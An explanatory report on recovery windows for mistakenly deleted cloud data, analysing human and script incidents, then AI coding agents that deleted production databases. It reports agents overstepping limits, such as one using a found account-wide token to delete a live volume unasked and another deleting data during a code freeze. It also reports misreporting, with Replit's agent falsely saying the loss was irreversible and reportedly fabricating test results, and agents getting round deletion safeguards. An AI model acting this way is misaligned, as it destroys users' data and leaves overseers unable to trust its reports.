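Customers can often choose the length of the recovery window in advance, within the provider's limits. They have less control over how long a mistaken deletion goes unnoticed, which depends mostly on who uses the data and how often. Once someone notices, the response time depends on how long the team needs to work out what is missing and find someone who can restore it. Google Cloud also advises allowing time for a very large restore to finish.

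### Five days and three minutes

The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident reports* (2025) describe an ordinary operator mistake. On Thursday 17 April 2025, the team that runs the ministry's data catalogue was worried that a database would run short of space over the four-day Easter weekend, so someone ran a clean-up script by hand. The team had used the script several times before, but it needed manual editing before each run.

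The script was meant to remove only old log entries. But the catalogue software keeps everything in one table, and a bug made the script delete the catalogue's contents and its users' permissions too. The team noticed at 09:00 on Tuesday, started restoring a snapshot at 09:50 and had the service back by 11:35. D was about five days and R was 50 minutes.

The database ran on RDS, which has no recovery window for deleted rows, so the team restored them from Thursday's snapshot. If the team had kept snapshots for only two days, it would have had nothing to restore. After a failed build, the team also had to turn off RDS deletion protection to replace the damaged database, and it turned protection back on afterwards.

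At Pinecone, a company that hosts databases for similarity search, D was tiny and R was long. In March 2023 Pinecone updated a script that deleted customers' free indexes after 14 days without use. A faulty query replaced the last-activity date of some active indexes with their creation date, so the script classified them as inactive and deleted 515.

The script ran at 15:00. An engineer noticed an unusually high number of inactivity alerts at 15:03, and customers started complaining two minutes later. The team stopped the deletions at 15:12, but most had already finished.

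Pinecone had no soft delete of its own, and Google had not yet added it to Cloud Storage. Pinecone contacted Google's support team at 16:08. Google confirmed at 05:00 the next morning that it could recover the files, and started the recovery at 14:27, more than 23 hours after the deletion. By the following afternoon Pinecone had restored all 515 indexes, though 19 lacked updates from the two hours before the script ran.

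Google probably still had the files because its deletion process includes an internal recovery period, which customers cannot rely on. If Google had destroyed deleted files after 12 hours, noticing the deletion within three minutes would not have saved them. With self-service soft delete, Pinecone could have started restoring the files the same afternoon.

### Deletions that continue until someone notices

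Some mistakes delete data gradually. Google's handbook contrasts a fault that reduces a million rows to ten within a minute with one that deletes ten rows a minute for weeks. People quickly notice an empty table, but a slow loss can go unrecognised for much longer.

When data is lost gradually, some of it may be recoverable and some not. Suppose a faulty job starts deleting the wrong data at a steady rate on day 0. Someone notices and stops it on day D, and the restore starts on day D + R.

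1. An item that the job deleted on day t stays recoverable until day t + W.
2. The item is already gone when the restore starts if t + W is earlier than D + R, which is the same as t being earlier than D + R − W.
3. The job deleted the same amount every day, so the lost items are this share of the total:

- lost share = (D + R − W) ÷ D

If the result is below 0, nothing is lost, and if it is above 1, everything is.

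For example, if someone notices a faulty job after 100 days, the window is 90 days and the restore starts at once, the lost share is (100 + 0 − 90) ÷ 100, or 10%. This is the data the job deleted in its first ten days. Each day the team waits before restoring adds another 1% of the total to the loss, so a five-day wait raises it to 15%.

When a mistake goes unnoticed for longer than the recovery window, operators can recover only the rows deleted within the window. At ten rows a minute, a job deletes 14,400 rows a day and takes 69 days to delete a million. If someone notices at that point, a 30-day window lets them recover 432,000 rows, or 43%. If the job had deleted the same million rows in one minute and someone had noticed that day, they could have recovered all of them.

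The steady rate is a simplification. A new clean-up job often has a backlog and may make most of its wrong deletions on its first run, making the loss larger than the formula gives. If the bug affects a feature that is becoming more popular, more of the deletions are recent and the loss is smaller.

### Facebook's restoration logs

Facebook has published unusually detailed evidence on detection delays. *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes the system of the same name, which carries out deletions on Facebook, Instagram and Facebook's dating service.

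Deleting an item on a social network should also delete some related items but not others. Deleting a group should delete its photos, but deleting a shared copy of a post should leave the original. Developers therefore label each type of link between items to specify whether DELF should delete the linked item too. An expert at Facebook reviewed 334 labels that developers had written over four days in June 2019 and found eight wrong ones. Five of those would have deleted data that Facebook should have kept. The researchers estimated, from the rate at which developers were adding links, that about two wrong labels entered the system every day.

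Facebook's DELF copies the data it deletes into a restoration log and keeps each entry for 90 days. It encrypts the entries with a new key each day and holds each key only in memory, also for 90 days. Once a key is gone, nobody can read the entries it encrypted, so Facebook keeps its promise to erase what users delete.

To undo a deletion, DELF works through the log in reverse, so that a user's phone number comes back before the account that refers to it. If another user has claimed the number, the restore stops. Similarly, Google Cloud can't restore a bucket when someone has taken its name.

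The researchers examined all 21 incidents between February and December 2019 in which Facebook deleted data by mistake, people found out through separate logging or user reports, and engineers used the restoration logs to recover. They give details of two.

- **Device records, April 2019.** A developer ran a job to delete records of users' devices that Facebook had created in error. Because of a bug, the job deleted a whole batch of records whenever one record in the batch was invalid. It removed about 100 million, which made it harder for people to log in. Alerts reached the team the same day, and two engineers restored the records in 12 hours.
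- **Instagram photos, October 2019.** Developers reused a type of link from discussion threads when they built a new way to share photos. The old label told DELF to delete the photo along with the thread, so anyone who shared a photo and then deleted their own share also deleted the original. Users destroyed about 17,000 photos this way, some of them popular public ones. User reports brought the bug to Facebook's attention within 10 days, and the restore took about 10 days more.

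The 21 incidents can't give a success rate, because the researchers selected incidents in which engineers had used the logs for recovery. The paper reports that only one incident in the period caused significant data loss. An application had been sending DELF requests to delete the wrong videos, and nobody noticed for two years, by which time the log entries had long expired. The researchers do not say whether this incident was one of the 21.

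The single loss is also likely an undercount. If a bug began deleting the wrong data in mid-2019 and went unnoticed for two years, Facebook would have discovered it in 2021, a year after the paper appeared. The incident the researchers did find must have started well before the period they studied.

### A bug that outlasted the backups

In July 2018 Facebook discovered that a bug had deleted hundreds of millions of videos. A temporary item and a permanent item could refer to the same video, and the code deleted the video when either item was deleted, so the video disappeared as soon as the temporary item expired. User reports led engineers to the bug 100 days after it was introduced.

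Engineers had no restoration log for these videos and had to use backups. Each video consisted of several files and dozens of database records, and nothing in the backups linked these pieces. The recovery took more than ten engineering teams 70 days, whereas two engineers recovered the device records in 12 hours.

Facebook kept backups for up to 90 days. The bug had lasted longer than that, so some videos were lost permanently. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues don't say how many. Assuming steady deletions, the formula gives a loss of 10% if the team secured every backup on day 100, and 80% if it let backups keep expiring until the end of the 70-day recovery. A team that discovers a slow deletion should therefore stop its backups from expiring before investigating further.

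### Google's 60 days

Google's three layers of delay, from the trash folder down to the storage system, reflect its own experience of data loss. Google's engineers studied 19 data recovery efforts and found that the most common user-visible losses involved deletions or broken references between records, caused by software bugs. The hardest cases were slow, low-level losses discovered weeks or months after the bug went live.

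The handbook advises against soft-deleting data for longer than 60 days because, in Google's experience, the majority of data problems and account hijackings come to light within that time. This finding does not come from the 19 recoveries, and it supports the advice only weakly, since a majority could be 55% or 95%. It also includes hijackings, which account owners may discover quickly because their password stops working or friends start receiving spam. A 60-day window fails in the minority of cases that take months to discover.

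The handbook doesn't give how long it took to notice the mistakes that soft delete reversed in Blobstore, Google's internal file service, but it gives exact dates for a 2012 mistake in Google Music.

Google Music had a job that removed audio files after users deleted them, but it became too slow as the service grew. On 6 February engineers ran a redesigned version for the first time. Its later stages depended on earlier ones having finished, and when the timing went wrong, the job deleted tracks that users still wanted.

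On 6 March a user reported that some tracks were being skipped, and the support team treated it as a streaming fault. The next day an engineer found that the deletion job had removed a reference to the audio. By 8 March the team had found that about 600,000 references were gone, affecting 21,000 users, and that afternoon it asked for a restore from tape.

D was 30 days, counted to when the engineer recognised the deletion, and R was one day. With a 30-day recovery window, the files deleted in the job's first run would have expired a day before the restore request. Google says that run alone removed hundreds of thousands of tracks. If the support team had recognised the cause on the day the user complained, it would have had a day to spare.

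Google had backed up the music to tape, which had no such deadline. Trucks brought more than 5,000 tapes from off-site storage, and the team restored 436,223 tracks by 13 March. The job had deleted about 161,000 others before anyone backed them up. Most of those were purchased or promotional tracks that Google could replace from its own store, and it had users' devices upload the rest again.

The team had rehearsed a large recovery a few weeks earlier and already had a new tool for matching files to tapes. A team that learns the procedure during the incident will have a longer R.

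### The delays against four windows

People who store personal files can take even longer to notice a loss. In 2014, Jan Curn tried to stop syncing some Dropbox folders to free up disk space, and the program crashed. He lost 8,343 photos and videos, according to *ExD* (2023), a paper on explaining deletion to users. He found out two months later while looking for a presentation, and by then most of the files were permanently gone.

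The next table applies the formula to this case and the others above, using only the detection delay and assuming that the restore starts immediately. For mistakes that went on for some time, the calculation uses a steady rate of deletion. The windows are hypothetical and mostly differ from the ones the services had.

The columns correspond to common settings. One is the 48-hour delay that Railway, a hosting company, had on some deletions, according to Tom's Hardware. The other three are the defaults for Google Cloud Storage, for keys on AWS and Google Cloud, and for Azure Key Vault.

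| Mistake | Who or what raised the alarm | Detection delay | Lost with 2 days | Lost with 7 days | Lost with 30 days | Lost with 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinecone indexes, 2023 | Alerts | 3 minutes | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Facebook device records, 2019 | Alerts | Same day | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ministry of Justice catalogue, 2025 | Staff, alerts and a user | About 5 days | Everything | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
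| Instagram photos, 2019 | Users | Up to 10 days | Up to 80% | Up to 30% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Google Music tracks, 2012 | A user | 30 days | 93% | 77% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Jan Curn's files, 2014 | The owner | About 2 months | Everything | Everything | Everything | Nothing |
| Facebook videos, 2018 | Users | 100 days | 98% | 93% | 70% | 10% |
| Facebook's wrong videos, found in 2019 | Users | 2 years | Over 99% | 99% | 96% | 88% |

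These eight cases illustrate how the condition works. They don't show how often each window succeeds, because they are simply cases that somebody published.

The estimate that Google Music would have lost nothing with a 30-day window is optimistic, because the team needed another day to request the restore, which makes the total 31 days. The loss is about 3% if the wrong deletions happened at a steady rate, but much larger if most of them happened on the first run.

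Companies noticed mistakes fastest when the mistakes set off alerts and immediately broke something visible. When they had to wait for users to miss something, it took days to years. People notice within minutes that they can't log in, but they may not look for an old video until an anniversary.

The delay can be longer than two years. *Why iCloud Fails* (2026) includes one user's account of a shared folder that vanished from a Mac in April 2023, although Apple's server still had a copy. A restart brought the folder back with no indication that it had been missing. However, some data was permanently lost, and the loss went undetected for nearly three years.

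### Alerts on the total deletion rate

After the Google Music incident, Google improved its monitoring to detect runaway deletions before users do. According to Google, engineers are often reluctant to set alerts on deletions because the number each user deletes varies so much. When one user clears out 5,000 old photos, the deletions look much like those caused by a bug. Google therefore adds up the deletions of all users and sets an alert on the total.

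Google suggests an extreme threshold, such as ten times the 95th percentile. The 95th percentile is the level that the rate stays at or below 95% of the time. Suppose a service deletes about a million files on a typical day and at most two million on 95 days out of 100. The alert goes off at:

- 10 × 2 million = 20 million files a day

Such an alert would rarely go off without good reason. If a job like the one at Facebook deleted 100 million records in a day, the alert would go off that day, probably within hours. The Instagram bug would never have set it off, because it deleted 17,000 photos over as many as ten days, which could be as few as 1,700 a day. In this example, a bug could delete 18 million wrong files every day without reaching the threshold.

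An alert on the total deletion rate shortens the time to detection, D, for sudden deletions, which people notice fairly quickly anyway. It does little for slow losses that go unnoticed until the recovery window has closed.

Customers can make the alert more sensitive by counting deletions separately for each kind of resource. A company might delete millions of temporary files a day but almost never delete a production database. Ten times a normal rate of zero is still zero, so it makes sense to alert on every database deletion.

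*Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale* (Noer and Roth, 2024) describes a Google Cloud metric that records how many bytes are deleted from each bucket, even if soft delete is off. Noer and Roth present it as a way to estimate what soft delete will cost, but a customer could also set an alert on it. Because the metric counts bytes, deleting a million 10 KB documents adds as much to it as deleting one 10 GB backup file. A team that stores small, valuable files in the same bucket as large, disposable ones would probably not notice the loss of the small files on a graph.

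Alerts also arrive after the deletions have begun. Pinecone's engineer reacted within three minutes, but the script had done most of the damage by the time the team stopped it nine minutes later. Alerts therefore work best when combined with a recovery window.

A limit inside the tool can stop a mistaken deletion before it happens. Microsoft's Entra Connect copies user accounts from a company's own directory to its cloud directory. If someone renames or deselects a group of accounts, the tool may try to delete all of them from the cloud. According to Microsoft, it blocks any export with more than 500 deletions by default and sends an email so that the administrator can check the list before anything is deleted.

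A limit of this kind works only when the tool has the whole list in advance, and the limit has to suit the size of the organisation. In a company with 200 employees, a mistake could delete every account without reaching the default limit. Microsoft advises administrators to adjust the default.

### Checks that look for missing data

Programs can also look for gradual data loss. Gmail checks its stored data for inconsistencies every day, and Google says its developers can count on finding out within 24 hours about bugs that introduce them. Google Drive checks that the files listed in its folders match the stored contents. In 2013 these checks found and repaired a problem that could otherwise have become an emergency.

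Gmail uses a significant share of its computing resources on these checks, so it splits the largest one into 10 to 14 parts and checks one part a day. A fault in one part could go unnoticed for up to two weeks, which is twice the default window of Google Cloud Storage. A company that relies on such a check should make its recovery window longer than a full cycle, with enough time left to start a restore.

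Facebook checks its deletion rules as well as its data. One of DELF's tests compares creation dates. If the linked item always existed before the link, deleting the link should probably leave the item alone. For example, a photo exists before anyone can like it, so removing a like shouldn't remove the photo.

Measured against developers' existing labels on a sample of 4,000 types of link, DELF's tests identified 89.5% of the types where deletion should stop at the link, and 93% of the types they identified were correct. Tests like these can expose a faulty rule without waiting for a user to notice that something is missing.

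Neither approach helps when a program deletes the wrong item along with every reference to it, because nothing is left inconsistent and the rule for that type of item may be correct. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot flag an application that requests the wrong deletion. Such a request caused the loss that went unnoticed for two years.

### Undos that nobody reports

The Facebook study and Google's handbook are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't check them. The companies also differ from most cloud customers in having billions of users who might report missing data, engineers on call at all hours and monitoring they built themselves. A small firm that opens its archive once a year has none of these, so it may well take longer to notice a mistake. But it will probably know within minutes if its only database disappears.

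The evidence is also old. The handbook came out in 2016 and draws on incidents from 2011 to 2013, and the Facebook incidents date from 2018 and 2019. Newer research mostly addresses other questions. *Achieving resilience* (Wunder et al., 2025), for example, examines how non-expert users lose and recover their own data, rather than how long operators take to notice a mistaken deletion in the cloud.

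Collections of incident reports don't show how often mistaken deletions are noticed in time. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) brings together 950 public reports from Atlassian, Google Cloud, GitHub, Azure and Google Workspace. Its failure categories include configuration errors, software bugs and resource exhaustion. A mistaken deletion could fall under either of the first two, so readers can't tell from the categories how many incidents were deletions, let alone how many were reversible.

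Even a complete collection of such reports would leave out most successful recoveries. Companies write reports about outages that their customers noticed, so an engineer who deletes the wrong bucket, realises it ten minutes later and restores it usually has nothing to report. Recovery windows have probably saved data far more often than the published cases suggest. But the reports also leave out the longest delays in noticing a deletion, because nobody can report a loss that they haven't discovered. These two gaps bias the estimate in opposite directions, and no published evidence shows which is larger.

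Cloud providers could answer much of this question, since they know when customers delete and restore resources. None of the three largest appears to publish this data. Noer and Roth, who work at Google, call accidental deletions "all too common" but don't say how many customers have used soft delete to reverse one.

Counting restores by day would be enough to test a default recovery window. If most customers restored their files on the first or second day of a seven-day window and hardly anyone did on the seventh, seven days would be long enough for nearly all the mistakes that people notice. If many restores came on the sixth and seventh days, other customers were probably noticing their mistakes on the eighth, too late to restore anything.

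## Deletions by AI agents: which protections held

People and ordinary scripts caused most of the mistaken deletions described so far. By 2026 AI agents were deleting live databases too, often while trying to fix something else. A cloud provider handles an agent's delete request like anyone else's, so a recovery window ought to protect against an agent's mistakes as well. That conclusion rests on four premises:

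1. The agent's request goes through an interface that has a recovery window.
2. The agent does not end the window itself, for example by sending a purge request.
3. Someone recognises the mistake and starts a restore before the window closes.
4. What the provider keeps is enough to get the service running again.

If any of these four premises is false, the customer needs another copy of the data or some luck to recover it. Even if each premise held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Nobody has measured the real rates, but the published cases give some idea of which premises fail.

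### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder told the story in Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X on Saturday 25 April 2026. The company used Cursor, a programming tool with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. According to Crane, this is what followed:

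1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway, the company's hosting provider, stored its data.
3. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API with the volume's identifier.
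5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the live production database, along with the backups attached to it.

The deletion took nine seconds. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and the API had no confirmation step.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. Crane presents this as a confession, but the model generated it in response to his question, and it may not describe what led to the deletion request. The request and the token are better evidence, and Railway confirms both.

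Reports disagree on the date of the deletion. Leib (2026), in the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, implies that it happened on Saturday 25 April. Crane, writing that Saturday, says it happened "yesterday afternoon" and places it on the day after 23 April, so it was Friday 24 April.

### A window in the dashboard but not in the API

In August 2025, Railway introduced a 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes to help customers who had moved too fast or picked the wrong environment (*Changelog #0252*, 2025). It covered deletions made in Railway's web dashboard, but for the next eight months, deletions made through the API were immediate and permanent.

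Railway's staff already knew that deletions through the API bypassed the 48-hour window. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer's database would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. In *Postgres volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting one of them with the `volumeDelete` request to clear the conflict, but picking the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The post doesn't say whether an agent was involved. Whoever sent the request made much the same mistake as the PocketOS agent, deleting a volume to get past an unrelated fault.

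If either deletion had gone through the dashboard, Railway would have queued the volume for deletion and emailed the owner a link to restore it. In the PocketOS case, there was therefore no recovery window for the agent to cut short, and Crane noticed the mistake almost at once.

### Two accounts of the deletion

Railway published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Tuesday 28 April. Abdelwahab agrees with Crane on the sequence of events but disagrees on several points about Railway's role.

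| | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Why the token could delete the volume | Nobody can limit a token by operation, environment or resource | Customers could create tokens for one workspace, project or environment, but the token page did not make the choice obvious |
| The backups | They sat on the same volume and went with it | The request deleted them in a cascade, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard |
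| Other copies | The newest one PocketOS could restore was three months old | Railway keeps "disaster backups" off site for every customer |
| Speed of the response | No answer on recovery after more than 30 hours | Data restored 30 minutes after the chief executive and Crane were in contact |

Both sides have a point about the token. Crane wanted one that could only change domains, but none of the account, workspace or project tokens that Abdelwahab lists is limited to one operation. However, the token used covered the whole account, and a token limited to a different environment could not have reached the production volume.

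The account of the backups is harder to assess. PocketOS got its data back, so Railway had a copy. Yet around March 2026 a Railway employee had told another customer, in the forum thread *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, that Railway did not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes. The employee who answered antjanlaban did not mention disaster backups either. Perhaps Railway keeps them for its own emergencies, and support staff either didn't know about them or weren't meant to offer them. As with Google's backups of its own systems, customers can't count on them.

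### Two days to reach the right person

Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. While Crane waited, PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup. He spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, as customers turned up to collect cars that the system had no record of.

On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as apparently restored in full. Both men told ABC that the restore took 30 minutes once they were in touch. It is unclear when they got in touch, because Crane quotes an early reply from Cooper in his post ("That 1000% shouldn't be possible") but later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly.

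In the formula D + R ≤ W, D was at most ten minutes and R was about two days, nearly all of it spent reaching someone who could start the restore. A 48-hour window that only Railway's staff could use would have been almost over by then. The restoration link in the email removes that wait.

### Railway's change and its gaps

Within a week, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API are now soft-deleted for 48 hours, as in the dashboard. The owner would now have that long to undo a request like the one in the PocketOS case. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups.

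Later threads on Railway's forum describe data that the new window does not cover, and some confusion about what it does.

- **Wiping.** Railway lets customers wipe a volume, which empties it without deleting it. A reply in *Production Data Loss*, a thread from May 2026, told a customer that there was no way back if they had wiped the volume. As of August, the documentation from Railway still said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.
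- **Replacing.** In May, siriuswitje (2026), in *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*, reported that Railway's own agent had attached a new, empty volume to a database in place of one holding 433 MiB of data, during an attempt at recovery. The customer was asking whether the original still existed. Railway says that its agent stages destructive operations for the user to review, but the customer's complaint was about a replacement, which may not count as one.
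- **Messages.** meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, ran the same delete command five times in August because the command reported success and the volume stayed in the list. Nothing in the message mentioned the 48 hours.
- **Documentation.** Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still described the deletion as permanent in August. Someone who read only that page might give up on a volume they could have restored.

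### Deletions with no window to go through

The course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people learning data skills, had no recovery window that its owner could use after its production database was deleted. Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, writes that in early 2026 he was moving another of his websites to AWS using Terraform and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Terraform can make this error when its record of what exists is missing or outdated.

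The agent was trying to clean up duplicates, but the Terraform command it ran destroyed the live network, services and database. *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, by deepakness, quotes Grigorev's summary that 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboards were gone and that "Automated snapshots were gone too". By default, Amazon's managed databases delete automated snapshots along with the database. AWS support recovered the data within about a day, but Grigorev could not have counted on that.

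In late July 2026, an AI agent destroyed a live database without making a delete request. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database of a personal website, hosted by Supabase, and let it repair the database's structure. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report based on the developer's Reddit post, describes the command that did the damage. The command is part of Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure, and it compares two versions of that structure. To do so, it needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that, according to Prisma, is emptied at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt.

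The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database's. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from an outdated folder that lacked two of them, so those two no longer existed. Because the database was still running on Supabase under the same name, a recovery window for deleted databases would not have applied.

Files deleted in a way that bypasses one recovery window can sometimes be restored through another. Nick Davidov, an investor, let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, remove temporary Office files from his computer. Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos* reports that the agent also deleted a folder of family photographs. It used terminal commands, which bypass the Trash, and the deletion had already synced to iCloud. But Apple keeps files deleted from iCloud Drive for 30 days, and Davidov used that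 feature to restore tens of thousands of items.

### Whether agents end the window themselves

None of these accounts describes an agent purging a resource during its recovery window. This is weak evidence for the second premise, because no window applied in the PocketOS, course platform and Supabase cases, leaving the agents nothing to purge.

There are reasons to doubt it. meirelon, who appears to have been a person working from the command line, ran the same command again because the volume seemed to have survived. An agent could see the same output and look for a stronger command, and many services have one. Railway's API can delete backups, so an agent with an account-wide token could probably remove the volume and then its backups.

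Agents can also get past a safeguard by following the bypass named in its error message, as Madden (2026) describes in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog. Engineers do the same with deletion protection flags, but an unattended agent can disable the protection and repeat the request before anyone notices. Prisma decided that warnings were not enough, and version 8 of its tool has neither a reset command nor a shadow database.

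An agent can purge a resource without choosing to, because some tools skip the recovery window by default. Terraform does this with Azure key vaults when the agent runs an ordinary destroy command.

### An undo that the agent said did not exist

The third premise mostly held, because the people involved noticed the deletions quickly. In July 2025 it nearly failed for a different reason. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, an online programming service. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change. The agent still deleted the production database, which, according to Dhaka Stream, held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

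The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not reverse the deletion. Vanlightly, a software engineer who has written about the case, says that Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and got his data back. Replit's guide for new users, which The Stack quotes, said that a rollback returns an application and its database to an earlier checkpoint. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described the rollback as a one-click restore.

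Lemkin believed the agent at first. If he had kept believing it, D would have been short but R would have been endless, and any recovery window would have expired without anyone trying to use it. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the agent also reportedly fabricated test results and data, which could hide a deletion and lengthen D as well.

Masad offered a refund, according to SFist (2025), and promised better rollback. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit also began automatically separating development databases from production ones. The earlier lack of separation probably let an agent developing the application reach live data, and it may also be why rolling back the development environment restored that data.

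Agents have also reported their own mistakes promptly, which an ordinary script does not do. In the Supabase case, the agent stopped a few minutes after the command and wrote that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* says that he came back to a note in which Claude listed the files it had deleted by accident and asked whether he could restore them from Dropbox, which he could. Without the note, he might not have noticed that the older files were gone until he next taught the course.

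An AI agent may be the first to report a deletion, but it may be wrong about whether the deletion can be undone. It makes sense to act on the report and to check the agent's recovery advice against the provider's documentation or with its support staff.

### What came back

Dropbox and iCloud kept the deleted files themselves, and Replit kept a checkpoint of the whole application. In the other cases, owners had to depend on backups or on the provider's staff, and some of those backups were incomplete.

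In the Supabase case, backups restored part of the data and the developer rebuilt much of the rest from other sources. After Claude Opus 5.5 deleted a developer's system drive in October 2026, he restored about 98% of it from daily backups, according to Life.ru's *«Это же безумие»*. He thought a syntax error in a command had caused the deletion.

The worst outcome in the group is also the one where an agent's role is least certain. In October the production company behind *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show, lost the finished edit of a whole season. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the server had deleted it, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human factors and a failed backup system, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s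 entire edit weeks before release* says that TV4's investigation attributed the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI. The raw footage survived, but the team has to edit the season again, and the broadcast has moved from 22 November to 2027.

| Case | What was deleted | Undo that applied to the deletion | How people found out | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A production database | Rollback to a checkpoint | Lemkin was working with the agent | The data, by rollback |
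| Course platform, early 2026 | Network, services, database and automated snapshots | None that the customer could use | Grigorev was working with the agent | The database, through AWS support |
| Family photos, 2026 | 15 years of photographs | iCloud's 30 days, after the deletion skipped the Trash | The owner | Tens of thousands of files |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A production volume and its backups | None in the API, 48 hours in the dashboard | The founder, within ten minutes | All the data, through Railway's staff |
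| Supabase website, July 2026 | The contents of 22 tables | None | The agent's own message | Part of the data from backups, more from other sources |
| Developer's system drive, October 2026 | The contents of the drive | None reported | The developer | About 98%, from daily backups |
| Swedish TV series, October 2026 (agent's role disputed) | A season's finished edit | None, and the backup had failed | Not reported | Nothing, though the raw footage survived |
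| Lecture notes, November 2026 | A syllabus and a year of notes | Dropbox | The agent's own message | The files |

Recovery worked in all three cases where a window or checkpoint applied and the owner used it. Most of the damage came through interfaces that had no recovery window. The cases are few, but they suggest that the most common failure is the lack of a window.

Written instructions worked poorly by comparison. Replit's agent had instructions not to change anything. Crane's project had rules against destructive commands, and Cursor advertised its own guardrails. Crane also cites an earlier episode, from December 2025, in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent ran further commands. An instruction influences what an agent is likely to do, but unlike a flag or a lock, it does not make the provider refuse the request.

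### What differs from a human mistake

A recovery window works equally well after a fast deletion and a slow one, because the speed of a deletion does not appear in D + R ≤ W. Speed still gets most of the attention. PocketOS lost its volume in nine seconds, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation against Claude Code that works out to about 466 files a second. A person takes about as long as an agent to send one `volumeDelete` request. However, a fast deletion removes the chance to stop halfway, which Atlassian still had during its 23-minute run.

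Credentials are a more important difference. Someone deleting a volume on Railway would normally use the dashboard, which had a recovery window. The agent at PocketOS was working in a programming tool, found a token on the disk and went directly to the API. When critics said that Crane should not have given the agent so much access, he replied, in a post quoted by Information Age, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Even if every tool a company gives an agent has a recovery window, the agent may still delete a resource without one, through an interface that nobody had considered.

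Abdelwahab also argues that a person stops and asks for help after a mistake, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. The documented cases are mixed. The Supabase agent and Baude's agent both stopped and reported the damage, but siriuswitje says that Railway's agent swapped the volume in the middle of a recovery. People keep going too, as engineers do when they write scripts to bypass a protection flag.

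### What stays the same

Many of the causes also appear in the reports on human errors. Someone confuses staging with production, a credential allows more than its owner realised, or the backups are stored alongside the data. Abdelwahab calls a token on disk and a direct API request the same contract that automated jobs have always used, and antjanlaban's request also used it.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service the previous December, after engineers let it make changes and it chose to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It also said the interruption affected a single service in one region in mainland China.

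Amazon's reply is right about the permissions, which made the deletion possible, but it leaves out the agent's choice to delete the environment. An engineer with the same excess access might well have repaired it instead. The case offers little evidence about recovery windows because the dispute is over an outage rather than lost data.

Grigorev took responsibility, writing that he had relied too much on the agent by letting it make and carry out the changes from start to finish. He did not blame the AI in an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* The developer who lost his system drive had turned off Claude Code's permission checks so it could work for hours without him. Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, recommended an automatic checking mode that he thought would very probably have stopped the deletion. Both developers had removed a step that slowed them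 down, which people also did long before AI agents existed.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

Eight cases, one of them disputed, cannot show how often agents delete things by mistake or how often a recovery window saves the data. Nobody publishes the number of agents with permission to delete, and successful recoveries go unreported, just as they do after human mistakes. Most of the accounts come from people who lost data or companies with an interest in defending themselves.

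Incident databases can repeat these problems and add others. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry dated 27 April with AI-generated text, lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. Crane had announced the recovery the day before, and the 30 hours were the time that had passed when he wrote his post. A count based on that entry would include a permanent loss that did not happen.

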